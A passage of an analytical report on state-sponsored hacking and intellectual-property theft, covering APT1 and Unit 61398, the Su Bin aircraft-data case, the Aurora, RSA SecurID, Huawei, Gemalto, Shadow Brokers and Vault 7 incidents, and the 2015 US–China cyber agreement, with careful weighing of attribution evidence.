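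Linking the intrusions to a particular army unit, and not just to Shanghai, relies more on similarities between the hackers and the unit. Unit 61398 is the cover name of a bureau in the General Staff department responsible for signals intelligence. It had its headquarters in Shanghai's Pudong district, where a twelve-storey building completed in 2007 had room for about 2,000 people. It recruited network specialists and required good English. Mandiant found an internal memo online in which managers at the state-owned China Telecom recommended giving the unit access for its fibre-optic cables at the army's proposed price, because the request concerned national defence.

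Some of the evidence Mandiant cited is weaker than the rest. Two of the four main Shanghai networks were registered at a Pudong address, but the address was for a contact at the network operator, so it is weak evidence of where the users were, and millions of people live in Pudong. APT1 had targeted at least four of the seven industries listed as strategic in China's five-year plan, but a group that steals from 20 industries will match almost any such list. A password that one operator often used, "2j3c1k", is more suggestive. Mandiant read it as an abbreviation of the Chinese for "2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section", and Unit 61398 is the 2nd Bureau of its department.

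Mandiant concluded that APT1 was either Unit 61398 or a secret organisation with the same mission and similar resources, working "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". This wording makes the alternative sound less plausible than it is, since another state body or a contractor in Shanghai would also fit most of the network evidence. The unit is still the best explanation, and American prosecutors also blamed it when they indicted some of its officers in 2014.

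In January 2013, the month before Mandiant published its report, China's Defence Ministry said it was "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the Chinese military of cyber attacks without conclusive evidence. Mandiant printed the statement at the front of the report. The report presented far more evidence than most accusers publish, but the final link to the unit was still circumstantial.

### Su Bin and the C-17

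Su Bin was a Chinese businessman and Canadian resident. His company, Lode-Tech, sold equipment for aircraft wiring and represented foreign suppliers in China, so he knew the aviation industry well. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted working with two hackers in China from October 2008 to May 2014 to copy military data from companies in the United States and elsewhere.

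Su helped choose the victims. In December 2009 he sent one of the hackers an email with the subject "Target" and a file of American executives' names and positions. The hackers usually got in by emailing a link to malicious code, according to Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014). Once inside, they sent Su lists of the files they could see and asked him which ones mattered.

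For the C-17, a military transport aircraft made by Boeing, Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders marked in yellow. At least 19 of these had names that referred to tests. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) adds that he translated stolen material, showed C-17 files to experts in China and helped write reports on their value. Prosecutors argued that his choices saved the hackers from downloading and examining files that nobody needed. The Soviet shopping lists had served the same purpose, but Su could see the victim's file names before he chose.

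The group also hid the data's destination more carefully than APT1 did. It set up relay machines in several countries to avoid "diplomatic and legal" difficulties, according to emails quoted in Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016). Summarising the original FBI complaint, Carr's *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC* (2014) reported that the group collected data outside mainland China and carried it in by hand. An investigator following the network traffic could therefore have traced the data only as far as the last relay.

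The hackers' own reports suggest that stealing the C-17 data cost far less than developing the aircraft. In one report, they claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes of data in 630,000 files, according to The Register (2014). The same report put the aircraft's research and development costs at $3.4 billion, according to Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified*. The hackers said they had spent 2.7 million yuan (about $439,000), but that figure comes from MajorGeeks' *Chinese hacker nailed in theft from Boeing*, a reposted news item that gives the volume of data as 85 gigabytes rather than 65. If these cost figures are all correct, developing the aircraft cost nearly 8,000 times as much as the theft.

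The comparison means very little, partly because the hackers had good reason to impress their readers: in another report, the group asked for support to go on collecting. Noel Neeman, an FBI agent who worked on the case, warned that the success and scope of the operation "could have been exaggerated", according to Security Affairs' *Chinese hacked Boeing contractors*. The hackers' figure also covers only the copying. A buyer would still have had to turn the files into an aircraft, and even 630,000 files might not have been the whole design.

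The FBI could check part of the claim. The Washington Times (2014) quotes Neeman as saying that a long list of files in the group's emails matched the files and folders on Boeing's systems in detail. Neeman concluded that the data had come directly from Boeing. The match is good evidence that the hackers had been inside Boeing's systems, but it does not show that they copied every file on the list.

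When prosecutors had to put a price on the damage, they counted only seven of the C-17's "technical orders" (official manuals), which they estimated had cost about $1.9 million to produce. An expert for Su put the figure at about $742,000. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* nevertheless states as fact that the hackers stole more than 630,000 files. A smaller number also differs between sources. Softpedia quotes the hackers' claim as including 85,000 folders, but the prosecutors' filing gives this as 85,000 files.

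The case also shows how easily an outsider can misjudge who is behind a theft. Carr thought the two hackers were mercenaries, which was reasonable in 2014 because the complaint said that Su looked for buyers and that the hackers worked with several Chinese organisations. By 2016 prosecutors were calling both hackers military officers, citing a report edited by Su that referred to the Chinese military's intelligence department and called a Chinese company part of "your department". A senior official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese national who conspired hack US defense contractors systems sentenced 46 months* said the hackers belonged to the Chinese air force.

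The motives were probably mixed. Su worked with state officers and admitted that he had hoped to sell the data, though he said he never earned anything from it.

### The F-35 files

The best-known design theft of the period involved the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with many partners, but there is less public evidence of the theft than its reputation suggests.

The largest claims come from the press. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. Lockheed disputed the report. In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published National Security Agency documents, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that listed details of the aircraft's radar and engine among the things Chinese hackers had taken. These documents are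 better evidence than the anonymous officials' accounts because the agency wrote them for its own use, but they give its conclusions without the supporting evidence.

The sworn evidence in the Su case is firmer but covers much less. In May 2012 Su emailed one of the hackers a version of the F-35's flight test plan that was partly in Chinese. The plan set out how many aircraft to test, what instruments to fit, how long each phase would last and how to find the limits of the aircraft's performance. John Korstian, the Lockheed engineer who wrote the original, told the court that it had taken 59,959 hours of work. He recognised his text in Su's copy, but the copy also contained pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist when he finished the plan in August 2001, so the hackers had probably stolen a later edition.

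The hackers might have taken the data from any of several companies. Prosecutors noted in a US Department of Justice filing that contractors shared their work with partners and subcontractors, and that investigators did not always know whose computers the hackers had broken into to get a file. Lockheed required its partners to protect the data, but a failure at any one of them could expose it.

A test plan would show a rival what Lockheed's engineers thought worth measuring and help it organise years of flight testing, but nobody could build a fighter from it. The 59,959 hours measure the labour Lockheed put into writing the plan, and its value to a Chinese designer may have been far higher or lower than that figure suggests. The filing confirms that a valuable F-35 document reached people whom prosecutors identified as Chinese officers, but not that terabytes were stolen or that such files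 helped China to build working aircraft.

The volume of a theft can also be a poor guide to its importance. In April 2010 one of the hackers sent Su photographs of a computer screen showing a training presentation for another stealth fighter, the F-22. The presentation covered the device that ejects missiles from inside the aircraft, which carries them internally to stay hard to detect on radar. Investigators later showed five of these images to the engineer who had written the presentation. He told the court that someone could use its drawings and descriptions to reconstruct much of the work behind the device. Five photographs are too small for a limit on outgoing traffic to have stopped them.

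### Discovery by outsiders

According to the report that MajorGeeks summarises, one of the hackers who broke into Boeing called its network "extremely complex" and described layers of firewalls and intrusion detection systems. A hacker who wants credit has reason to exaggerate the defences too. But if the description is roughly right, Boeing had bought the standard protections of the time, and a patient group guided by an expert got past them.

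Outsiders exposed most of these thefts. The FBI built its case against Su largely on the group's emails, some of which had gone through free email services. Mandiant did not report how many of APT1's victims had noticed the group themselves, but the group kept its access for nearly a year on average, which suggests that most noticed late or not at all.

An outside investigator who had worked on several break-ins could recognise a server that a single victim would not. Mandiant released more than 3,000 such clues with its report, including domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. The company expected APT1 to change its methods in response, which would make the group harder to track.

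Until then, APT1 had had little reason to change. In 2006 the Japanese branch of the antivirus company Symantec had published a malware description that included an address under hugesoft.org. The domain was still in use more than six years later, and its owner had extended the registration in September 2012.

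## Source code, security keys and hacking tools as targets, 2009 to 2021

While APT1 was copying companies' documents in bulk, other intruders were looking for source code and keys that would give them access to more targets. American and British agencies also collected code and keys. The American agencies then lost many of their own hacking tools, some of which a thief could use immediately.

### Google's source code

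In mid-December 2009 Google noticed intruders in its corporate network. The company's statement of 12 January, *A new approach to China* (2010), describes an attack from China that led to the theft of intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. McAfee, an American security company, named the campaign Operation Aurora and traced it to a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

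Google did not say what it had lost. The fullest account comes from one anonymous person who knew about the investigation and spoke to the New York Times. The Register's *Cyberattack lifted Google password system code, says report* (2010) summarises that account. The intruders sent an instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked a link in it. From that employee's computer they reached the machines of an important group of developers at the company's Californian headquarters. They seemed to know the names of the people who worked on Gaia, the system that handles sign-in for Gmail and almost all of Google's other services. They may have found them in an internal staff directory, which they had also opened. They copied Gaia's source code to machines at Rackspace, a hosting company in Texas, and then to an unknown destination.

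The thieves do not appear to have taken any Gmail user's password. To get into an account using Gaia's code, they would still have had to find a flaw in it that they could exploit from outside, and nobody has shown publicly that they did.

George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, said in CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code* that many companies guarded their financial systems tightly but left their source code repositories "broadly accessible" to anyone already inside. Programmers in several countries had to work on the same code, so the repositories had many ways in, and few companies kept good records of who copied what. McAfee examined Perforce, the repository software that Google used, and found that it sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. Perforce (2010) replied that hackers seeking intellectual property would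 naturally look where companies kept it.

Those flaws probably made little difference. Alex Stamos, a partner at the security firm Isec Partners, told CIO that the Aurora intruders did not have to break into any repository, because they controlled engineers' computers that already had access. He thought most engineers had access to far more than they needed. At Google, 8,000 engineers could reach a Perforce server that held about 600 gigabytes, so an attacker had thousands of computers to try. Copying all 600 gigabytes would have taken four weeks at the average rate of APT1's largest theft.

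The intruders had other aims too. Google said that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but that the intruders had reached only two accounts and seen only subject lines and account details such as the creation date. Unnamed current and former American officials told The Japan Times (2013) that the intruders had also opened a database of court orders for surveillance of Gmail users. The database could have shown China which of its agents the Americans suspected. The officials did not know how much the intruders had learned from it.

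In its 2010 statement, Google traced the attack to China but did not accuse the government. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, later called it "an attack attributed to the Chinese government", without saying who had attributed it or how (Walker (2022)). An American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in late 2010 quotes a Chinese contact who said the country's top leadership had directed the operation, but this is a single person's claim. The choice of targets is better evidence of government involvement, since few criminals would care about activists' email or surveillance orders.

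Walker described Google's old security as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle", meaning that someone who got past the outer defences had wide access inside. Google therefore started BeyondCorp, a redesign in which each request was granted or refused based on who the user was and what data they wanted, regardless of whether they were on the office network. It also set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in its own and other companies' software.

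Checking users and devices is less effective against an intruder who has taken over an engineer's computer and requests only what that engineer is allowed to see. Google seems to have reached a similar view. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a successor to BeyondCorp that decides separately whether to allow each action by a person or an AI agent, and considers what the user should be working on. It reports that early internal versions detect misuse of access better, but gives no figures.

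### The values behind RSA's tokens

The American security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing number. A token calculates the number from the time and a secret value called a seed. The customer's server has the same seed and checks the number by doing the same calculation. Someone who has the seed can therefore produce the right numbers without the token, but they still need to know whose token it is and, usually, that person's PIN or password. Dave Castignola, an RSA vice-president at the time, told Malicious Life that something like 80 million people in sensitive positions relied on the product.

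In early 2011 intruders sent two emails with the subject "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of RSA employees. One employee retrieved the message from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash and installed a backdoor, according to RSA's account in Breaking Defense (2012). Ten years later, RSA's former chief technology officer, Sam Curry, said in Cybereason's *RSA Breach* that the intruders had first hacked a recruitment partner with much weaker security, and that the email seemed to come from there. The backdoor was a customised build of Poison Ivy, which Curry already considered old.

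RSA kept its seeds on a single server that staff called the seed warehouse. Andy Greenberg's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, published in Wired in 2021, describes how RSA analyst Todd Leetham followed the intruders' traces to it. The intruders had spent nine hours copying seeds to a hacked server at Rackspace, whose machines the Aurora intruders had reportedly used. The logs contained the password to the hacked server, so Leetham logged in and found the stolen seeds in a compressed file. The intruders moved the file seconds before he entered the command to delete it, and the server returned "File not found".

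RSA announced the breach on 17 March 2011, 21 hours after its managers had become certain of it. According to Finextra, the company said it was confident that nobody could use the stolen information for a successful direct attack on a SecurID customer. It changed its position in an open letter of 6 June, summarised in Converge Digest's *RSA Comments on SecureID Breach* (2011), which confirmed that attackers had used information from the theft in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin. Lockheed's analysts had at first taken the intruder, who had valid credentials, for a new colleague. Lockheed said it had lost no data, but SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that security experts were sceptical. RSA did not confirm reports of attacks on two other defence contractors, Northrop Grumman and L-3.

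Curry now doubts that the stolen seeds were ever usable. They were encrypted, and RSA did not know at first whether the thieves also had the decryption key. Five weeks after the first break-in, attackers tried to get back in, and in October 2011 RSA found evidence that they had been looking for that key. Curry concluded that they had never had it and that the breach was "probably a non-event". RSA decided not to tell anyone, to avoid more bad publicity.

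Curry's account is hard to reconcile with the June letter. If he is right, Lockheed's attackers must have obtained working codes another way, such as by recording them as employees typed them, and RSA left a false confirmation uncorrected for ten years. The letter is probably the better evidence, because RSA wrote it while it was investigating and the admission was expensive, whereas Curry has an obvious interest in his old company's reputation. General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, also told the Senate that the theft had led to an attack on at least one contractor by people with "counterfeit credentials" (Alexander (2012), in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*), though he may only have been repeating what RSA had said in June.

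At the same hearing Alexander named China as the culprit but did not give his evidence. Curry recalled about eight people who took regular lunch breaks and worked office hours almost exactly twelve hours ahead of or behind Massachusetts, which also suggests China. He also described a second, more skilled group from the same country that had hacked the first, but no other account supports this.

RSA could at least make the stolen seeds worthless by replacing the tokens, and it offered to do so. Cyber Command replaced every RSA token in the Defense Department and afterwards saw no intrusions there connected with the theft. Replacement works only if the owner knows about the loss, however, and RSA learned of it because an employee noticed an odd stream of data leaving the company. (When hackers later stole a signing key from Microsoft, a customer noticed first.)

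### The NSA inside Huawei

By 2010 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, in an operation called Shotgiant. Two publications reported this in March 2014, citing NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) reports that the agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army and to learn how to break into networks that used Huawei's equipment. The NSA explained in one document that "many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products."

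The NSA read the email of senior Huawei executives and copied a list of more than 1,400 customers along with training material for engineers. Schneier's *NSA Hacks Huawei* notes that it also took the source code of some products. NSA staff wrote that they had more data than they knew how to use, in a document quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, told IEEE Spectrum that analysts would have searched the code for back doors. They could have used the same search to find flaws to exploit, much as the thieves of Gaia's code might have done.

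American officials said that their agencies did not steal from foreign companies to help American ones. The published documents fit that claim, since they describe spying on Huawei and its customers but mention no competitor that received the code. Jack Goldsmith, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, called the distinction "self-serving hairsplitting". Huawei still lost the same things that Google had lost, and a Huawei executive said the NSA was doing to his company what Washington accused China of doing through it.

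The NSA's operation against Huawei is among the better-documented operations by any state, because the agency's own staff described it in papers they did not expect outsiders to read. The papers show that the NSA got into Huawei and wanted to exploit its products, but the published parts do not show how many foreign networks the agency entered through those products.

### Keys to mobile phone calls

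A SIM card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator keeps a copy. The phone and the network use the key to encrypt calls, so on an older 2G network, someone who has it can record the radio signal and decrypt it without asking the operator or breaking the encryption. The card manufacturer also has the keys at first, because it puts them on the cards and sends the operator a matching list.

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ intercepted these lists on their way to the operators. GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (27 April 2010), an internal paper later leaked by Snowden, describes how staff automated the work between January and April of that year. Their system searched the communications of people likely to handle keys. The Register reports that it collected more than 106,000 keys for identifiable SIM cards between December 2009 and March 2010. According to Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ*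 (2015), a joint British and American unit also hacked the internal network of Gemalto, a French-Dutch company that was then the world's largest SIM-card maker.

Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the story appeared. It had noticed someone spying on the office network of a French site in June 2010, and in July it had caught fake emails with malicious attachments, sent to a customer in its name. It concluded that a British and American operation had "probably happened". But it said the intruders had reached only office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. Most of its customers already used a secure system for exchanging keys.

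The company also found apparent mistakes in the documents. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators listed, including a Somali operator from which the agencies had reportedly taken 300,000 keys. The list of its card-processing centres included three countries where it had none. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges GCHQ counted, about 2%, came from SIM makers.

Experts doubted that Gemalto could know so much so soon. Brian Honan, an adviser to the European police agency Europol, told Infosecurity Magazine that comparable investigations had taken months. The Intercept (2015), which had broken the story, cited experts who called some of the company's security claims highly questionable and said it had made errors about phone technology. Gemalto had claimed, for instance, that 3G and 4G networks were immune, although they too derive their encryption from the secret on the card.

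Gemalto's reply and the documents conflict less than the headlines suggested. GCHQ's paper describes intercepting keys in transit, which did not require entering Gemalto's protected systems, and the intrusions that Gemalto noticed came after GCHQ had collected those 106,000 keys. There is therefore good evidence that GCHQ intercepted weakly protected lists of keys, but not that it stole keys in bulk from inside Gemalto. However, intruders this capable may have left no traces for a six-day investigation to find. Gemalto said that most 2G cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, so the keys GCHQ obtained probably expired quickly.

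### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some of the NSA's hacking tools online and offered to auction the rest. Journalists at The Intercept found good evidence that the tools were genuine. The leaked code contained a sixteen-character string that NSA operators were supposed to use with one program, according to an unpublished agency manual from Snowden's files.

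On 14 April 2017 the group gave away a collection of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for Microsoft Windows. The best known, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over a computer across a network without anyone opening an attachment or typing a password. The collection was close to a finished product, since it also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor to install after an exploit succeeded, and FuzzBunch, a program for choosing an exploit and aiming it at a target.

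Microsoft had fixed the flaw on 14 March, a month before the release. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. But many organisations had not installed the update, and on 12 May the WannaCry program used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment. Europol counted about 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within days. Hospitals in England had to turn patients away. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

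NotPetya followed on 27 June. The same two governments said Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, and destroyed data at companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The leaked tools caused only part of that, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others that had Microsoft's security update.

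Nobody has explained publicly how the Shadow Brokers got the files. Suspicion fell on Russian intelligence, on an NSA insider and on an operator who might have left tools on a hacked server. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home as much as 50 terabytes of government data over two decades. He was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

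### Vault 7

The CIA lost hacking tools to one of its own programmers, Joshua Schulte, who had written such tools at the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence. He copied the centre's files from a backup in 2016, and on 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish them under the name Vault 7, starting with more than 8,000 documents. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child abuse.

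An internal CIA report from October 2017, which Senator Ron Wyden published in part in 2020, explains why he could do it. The centre had not separated its most sensitive tools from one another, staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The report estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that reflects how little the system had recorded. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, from WikiLeaks. Its investigators wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the CIA might still not have known.

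Vault 7 caused no outbreak like WannaCry, although the thief had taken a great deal. WikiLeaks released mostly manuals and notes and held back most of the working code. Readers could learn what the CIA could do but would have had to write the programs again themselves. The notes also helped defenders such as Cisco, which studied them and found and fixed a serious flaw in 318 models of its network equipment.

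### China's accusations against the United States

The two leaks also gave Chinese investigators material to compare with what they found on Chinese networks. Since 2020, the investigators have published several accusations against the NSA and the CIA, and the evidence varies a lot.

The strongest evidence is a technical report published in February 2022 by Pangu Lab, a Chinese security company. In 2013 its researchers found an unusual backdoor, which they called Bvp47, on a server at an important Chinese organisation. Only someone with a particular private key could operate it, and the researchers could not test it fully until they found that key among the Shadow Brokers' files. Nobody can work out such a key from the backdoor, and the infection was older than the leak. Bvp47 therefore almost certainly came from the same source as the leaked tools, which was the NSA. Anyone else using it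 in 2013 would have had to steal it first.

In 2020 another Chinese company, Qihoo 360, accused the CIA of spying for eleven years on Chinese aviation companies, research institutes and others. The company based its accusation on similarities between malware it had collected and the tools described in Vault 7. These similarities are reasonable evidence for infections from before March 2017, when the descriptions became public, but much weaker evidence for later ones, because outsiders could by then have imitated the tools.

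In September 2022 Qihoo 360 and a government body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, said that the NSA had taken more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They listed 41 tools and said that 16 were identical to ones the Shadow Brokers had released. They also said that 98% of the attacks had taken place during American office hours and none on American public holidays. American investigators had used similar evidence about working hours against Russia and China, and it could be faked just as easily in this case. By 2022 anyone could have used the leaked tools, though it would have been odd for another state to rely on so many of them for years.

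In December 2024, CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, published the accusation with the least evidence. It described two attacks by what it called a suspected American intelligence agency. In the first, which began in August 2024, the attackers took over a document-security system at an institute that designs advanced materials. They used its update server to install malicious programs on more than 270 computers and stole trade secrets. In the second, which began in May 2023, they entered the mail server of a large company in smart energy and digital technology through a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, then moved on to more than 30 other devices.

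CNCERT did not name the victims or the agency. Two longer reports in January 2025 added relay addresses, dates and the familiar argument that the attackers' activity matched American working hours and holidays, but they gave no evidence tying the attacks to known NSA or CIA tools that was as strong as the key to Bvp47. The attacks are plausible, and an agency that had hacked Huawei could have carried them out, but readers outside China still have to take the attribution largely on trust. The charge that an American agency took trade secrets also contradicts what the US government says about its own spying, and the reports don't show whether an American company received the secrets.

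### Tools copied before the leak

At least one Chinese group had an NSA tool before the Shadow Brokers released anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) reports that a group of that name, also known as APT3, used a version of the DoublePulsar backdoor from March 2016, thirteen months before its public release. The first known targets were in Hong Kong and Belgium. The group delivered the backdoor with a program it had written itself, which exploited two Windows flaws, one of them still a zero-day when Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018.

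Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had FuzzBunch or the rest of the NSA's collection, which the group would probably have taken if it had broken into the agency's store. The company therefore thought Buckeye had most likely captured the tool from network traffic during an NSA attack and built its own version. It considered theft from a poorly protected NSA server or help from an insider less likely. This is an inference from what Symantec did not find, but it fits the evidence that Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and seemed newer.

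Check Point, an Israeli security company, found an earlier case. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that let an attacker with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Lockheed Martin's incident response team had reported an exploit for the flaw, and Microsoft linked the exploit to APT31, another Chinese group. Check Point's *The Story of Jian* (2021) compared it with EpMe, a 2013 NSA exploit for the same flaw that had gone largely unnoticed in the Shadow Brokers' files. The Chinese version, which Check Point named Jian after a double-edged sword, dated from 2014 and shared so much with EpMe that the researchers concluded APT31 had copied it.

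APT31 could have captured EpMe when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, when the NSA attacked another target that APT31 was watching, or by breaking into machines the NSA used. Check Point could not tell which. In each case, the NSA exposed its tool by using it, and it may not have known for years that another group had a copy. Jian also makes attribution harder, because an investigator who relied only on recognising the code could have blamed the wrong country.

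These cases are the closest precedents for the theft of something that can be used immediately. A buyer of Boeing's C-17 files would still have had to build the aircraft, whereas anyone who downloaded the Shadow Brokers' release needed only a computer, some skill and a target that had not installed the update. WannaCry's developers still had to build a self-spreading program around EternalBlue, and Buckeye and APT31 seem to have reconstructed tools from whatever they could capture. But such groups already had the skills to do this, and the work on WannaCry took four weeks at most.

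Unlike copied model weights, stolen keys and exploits are useful only for a limited time. RSA's customers could discard their tokens, and Microsoft could fix a flaw for every Windows user, but these remedies worked only if customers and users acted in time. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed an update that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

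## Indictments and the 2015 US–China agreement

In May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant published its report on APT1, American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking American companies. In September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal business secrets to help its companies. By mid-2016 the number of Chinese intrusions detected by one leading security company had fallen by about 90%. This decline began too early for the agreement to have started it, and the actual number of thefts may not have fallen.

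### The American distinction

The United States has never promised not to spy on foreign companies. It distinguishes between spying for national security, which it considers normal, and stealing business secrets to give domestic companies an advantage. Announcing the charges in 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder said that success in the market should depend on a company's ability to compete, "not on a sponsor government's ability to spy and steal business secrets".

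Whether a theft breaks this rule depends on who benefits from it. The NSA could break into Huawei without violating the rule, as long as no American competitor received the source code. The rule also allows some thefts from the United States. In 2015 the government's personnel office discovered that hackers had copied the files of about 22 million people, including applicants for security clearances. American officials suspected China, but James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that the United States would have done the same given the chance.

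Chinese officials denied commercial espionage rather than defending it. According to DW's *US alleges China cyber spying*, they called the 2014 charges "made up". A state-run newspaper wrote that Snowden's leaks had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

Jack Goldsmith's complaint about the Huawei operation, that the distinction is self-serving, has some merit. A country whose companies own many of the secrets worth stealing gives up little by agreeing not to steal such secrets. The distinction is also less natural in China, where the state owns many of the largest companies and a stolen design that helps one of them also helps the state. These points don't make the rule a bad one, but they suggest that China was more likely to accept it under pressure than out of conviction.

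Even someone who accepts the rule against theft for commercial advantage may be unable to apply it, because investigators can sometimes see what was taken but rarely who used it. FireEye, the security company that by then owned Mandiant, often saw Chinese groups take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve an army or a manufacturer equally well.

### The charges against five officers

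The indictment covered thefts between 2006 and 2014 from five companies and a trade union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* summarises the 31 counts. One defendant, Wang Dong, was allegedly the "UglyGorilla" whose signature Mandiant had found in APT1's malware.

Several thefts came when the stolen information would have been especially useful to Chinese companies. In 2010 Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company over the terms, including how much technology to transfer. Prosecutors alleged that an officer named Sun Kailiang stole Westinghouse's designs for the pipes inside the plants that year, and that in 2010 and 2011 he took emails from the managers responsible for the relationship. SolarWorld, a maker of solar panels, lost thousands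 of files in 2012, at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese competitors were selling panels in America below fair value. The files covered its costs, its production lines and its lawyers' advice on the trade dispute.

US Steel was fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers in 2010. Shortly before a preliminary ruling in one of them, Sun sent malicious emails to US Steel employees. Three days later, Wang copied a list of the company's computers and then looked for vulnerable servers on the list. The summary does not mention him taking any steelmaking secrets. The aluminium company Alcoa received a malicious email about three weeks after it announced a partnership with a Chinese state company.

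Little of the stolen information was technology in the usual sense. The Westinghouse designs and some of SolarWorld's production data were, but most of the rest would have helped someone in a negotiation or a lawsuit. Such information goes out of date quickly, but the recipient can use it without a factory or engineers.

The timing is suggestive but does not prove who received the files, because a unit that broke into at least 141 organisations would have hit some of them during a trade dispute by chance. The allegation about another officer, Huang Zhenyu, is harder to attribute to chance. Prosecutors say Unit 61398 assigned him to do programming for a state-owned company between 2006 and at least 2009. The work included a "secret" database for intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies. The same company opposed US Steel in its trade litigation. If the allegation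 is true, it directly links the hackers to a commercial customer, which Mandiant's evidence did not.

No court has tested the charges against the five officers, because none of them has stood trial. Su Bin, whom prosecutors charged that August, did plead guilty, but he lived in Canada, where the police could arrest him. Even if the officers had come to the United States, Goldsmith thought it would be very difficult to prove the charges without revealing a lot about how the US government spied on the Chinese government.

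The charges also set a precedent. The Benton Institute's *The Chinese hacking indictments* summarises a commentary that warned other countries could charge uniformed Americans in the same way. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list for hacking.

### What the presidents agreed

In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. By September the press was reporting that his administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies, and a week before President Xi visited Washington, Obama said publicly that he was preparing measures.

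The United States and China agreed in 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015).

The commitment covered only theft by computer, so it did not mention recruiting a company's engineers. It also did not cover spying on governments or stealing from companies for military or intelligence purposes. It would therefore have allowed the theft of the C-17 files if they were meant for the Chinese air force, and of RSA's seeds if the thieves wanted them to get into defence contractors. A stolen AI model could be useful to an army, an intelligence service and a company at once, which would make a violation very hard to prove.

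Xi described the commitment more broadly. In the official transcript, The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property, and he did not mention commercial advantage. Taken literally, this would also have ruled out copying Huawei's source code. The written text is a better guide to what the two sides had negotiated.

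The two countries agreed to hold ministerial meetings on cybercrime twice a year, set up a hotline, and help with each other's investigations. The agreement included no inspections or penalties. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but said the question was whether "words [are] followed by actions" and kept the option of sanctions.

The promised cooperation had mixed results. China soon announced that it had arrested the hackers behind the theft of the American personnel files, according to Scientific American's *How the Chinese Cyberthreat Has Evolved*. This was an odd first case because the agreement did not forbid stealing government files. Outsiders also could not check whether China had arrested the right people. The Justice Department later asked for help with a case against three employees of a Chinese security company,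 received "no meaningful response", and charged the three in November 2017.

### FireEye's count

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) has the best public numbers. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted a compromise whenever one of these groups entered a victim's network from outside, and found 262 between early 2013 and May 2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries. One of those 80 affected a Chinese conglomerate.

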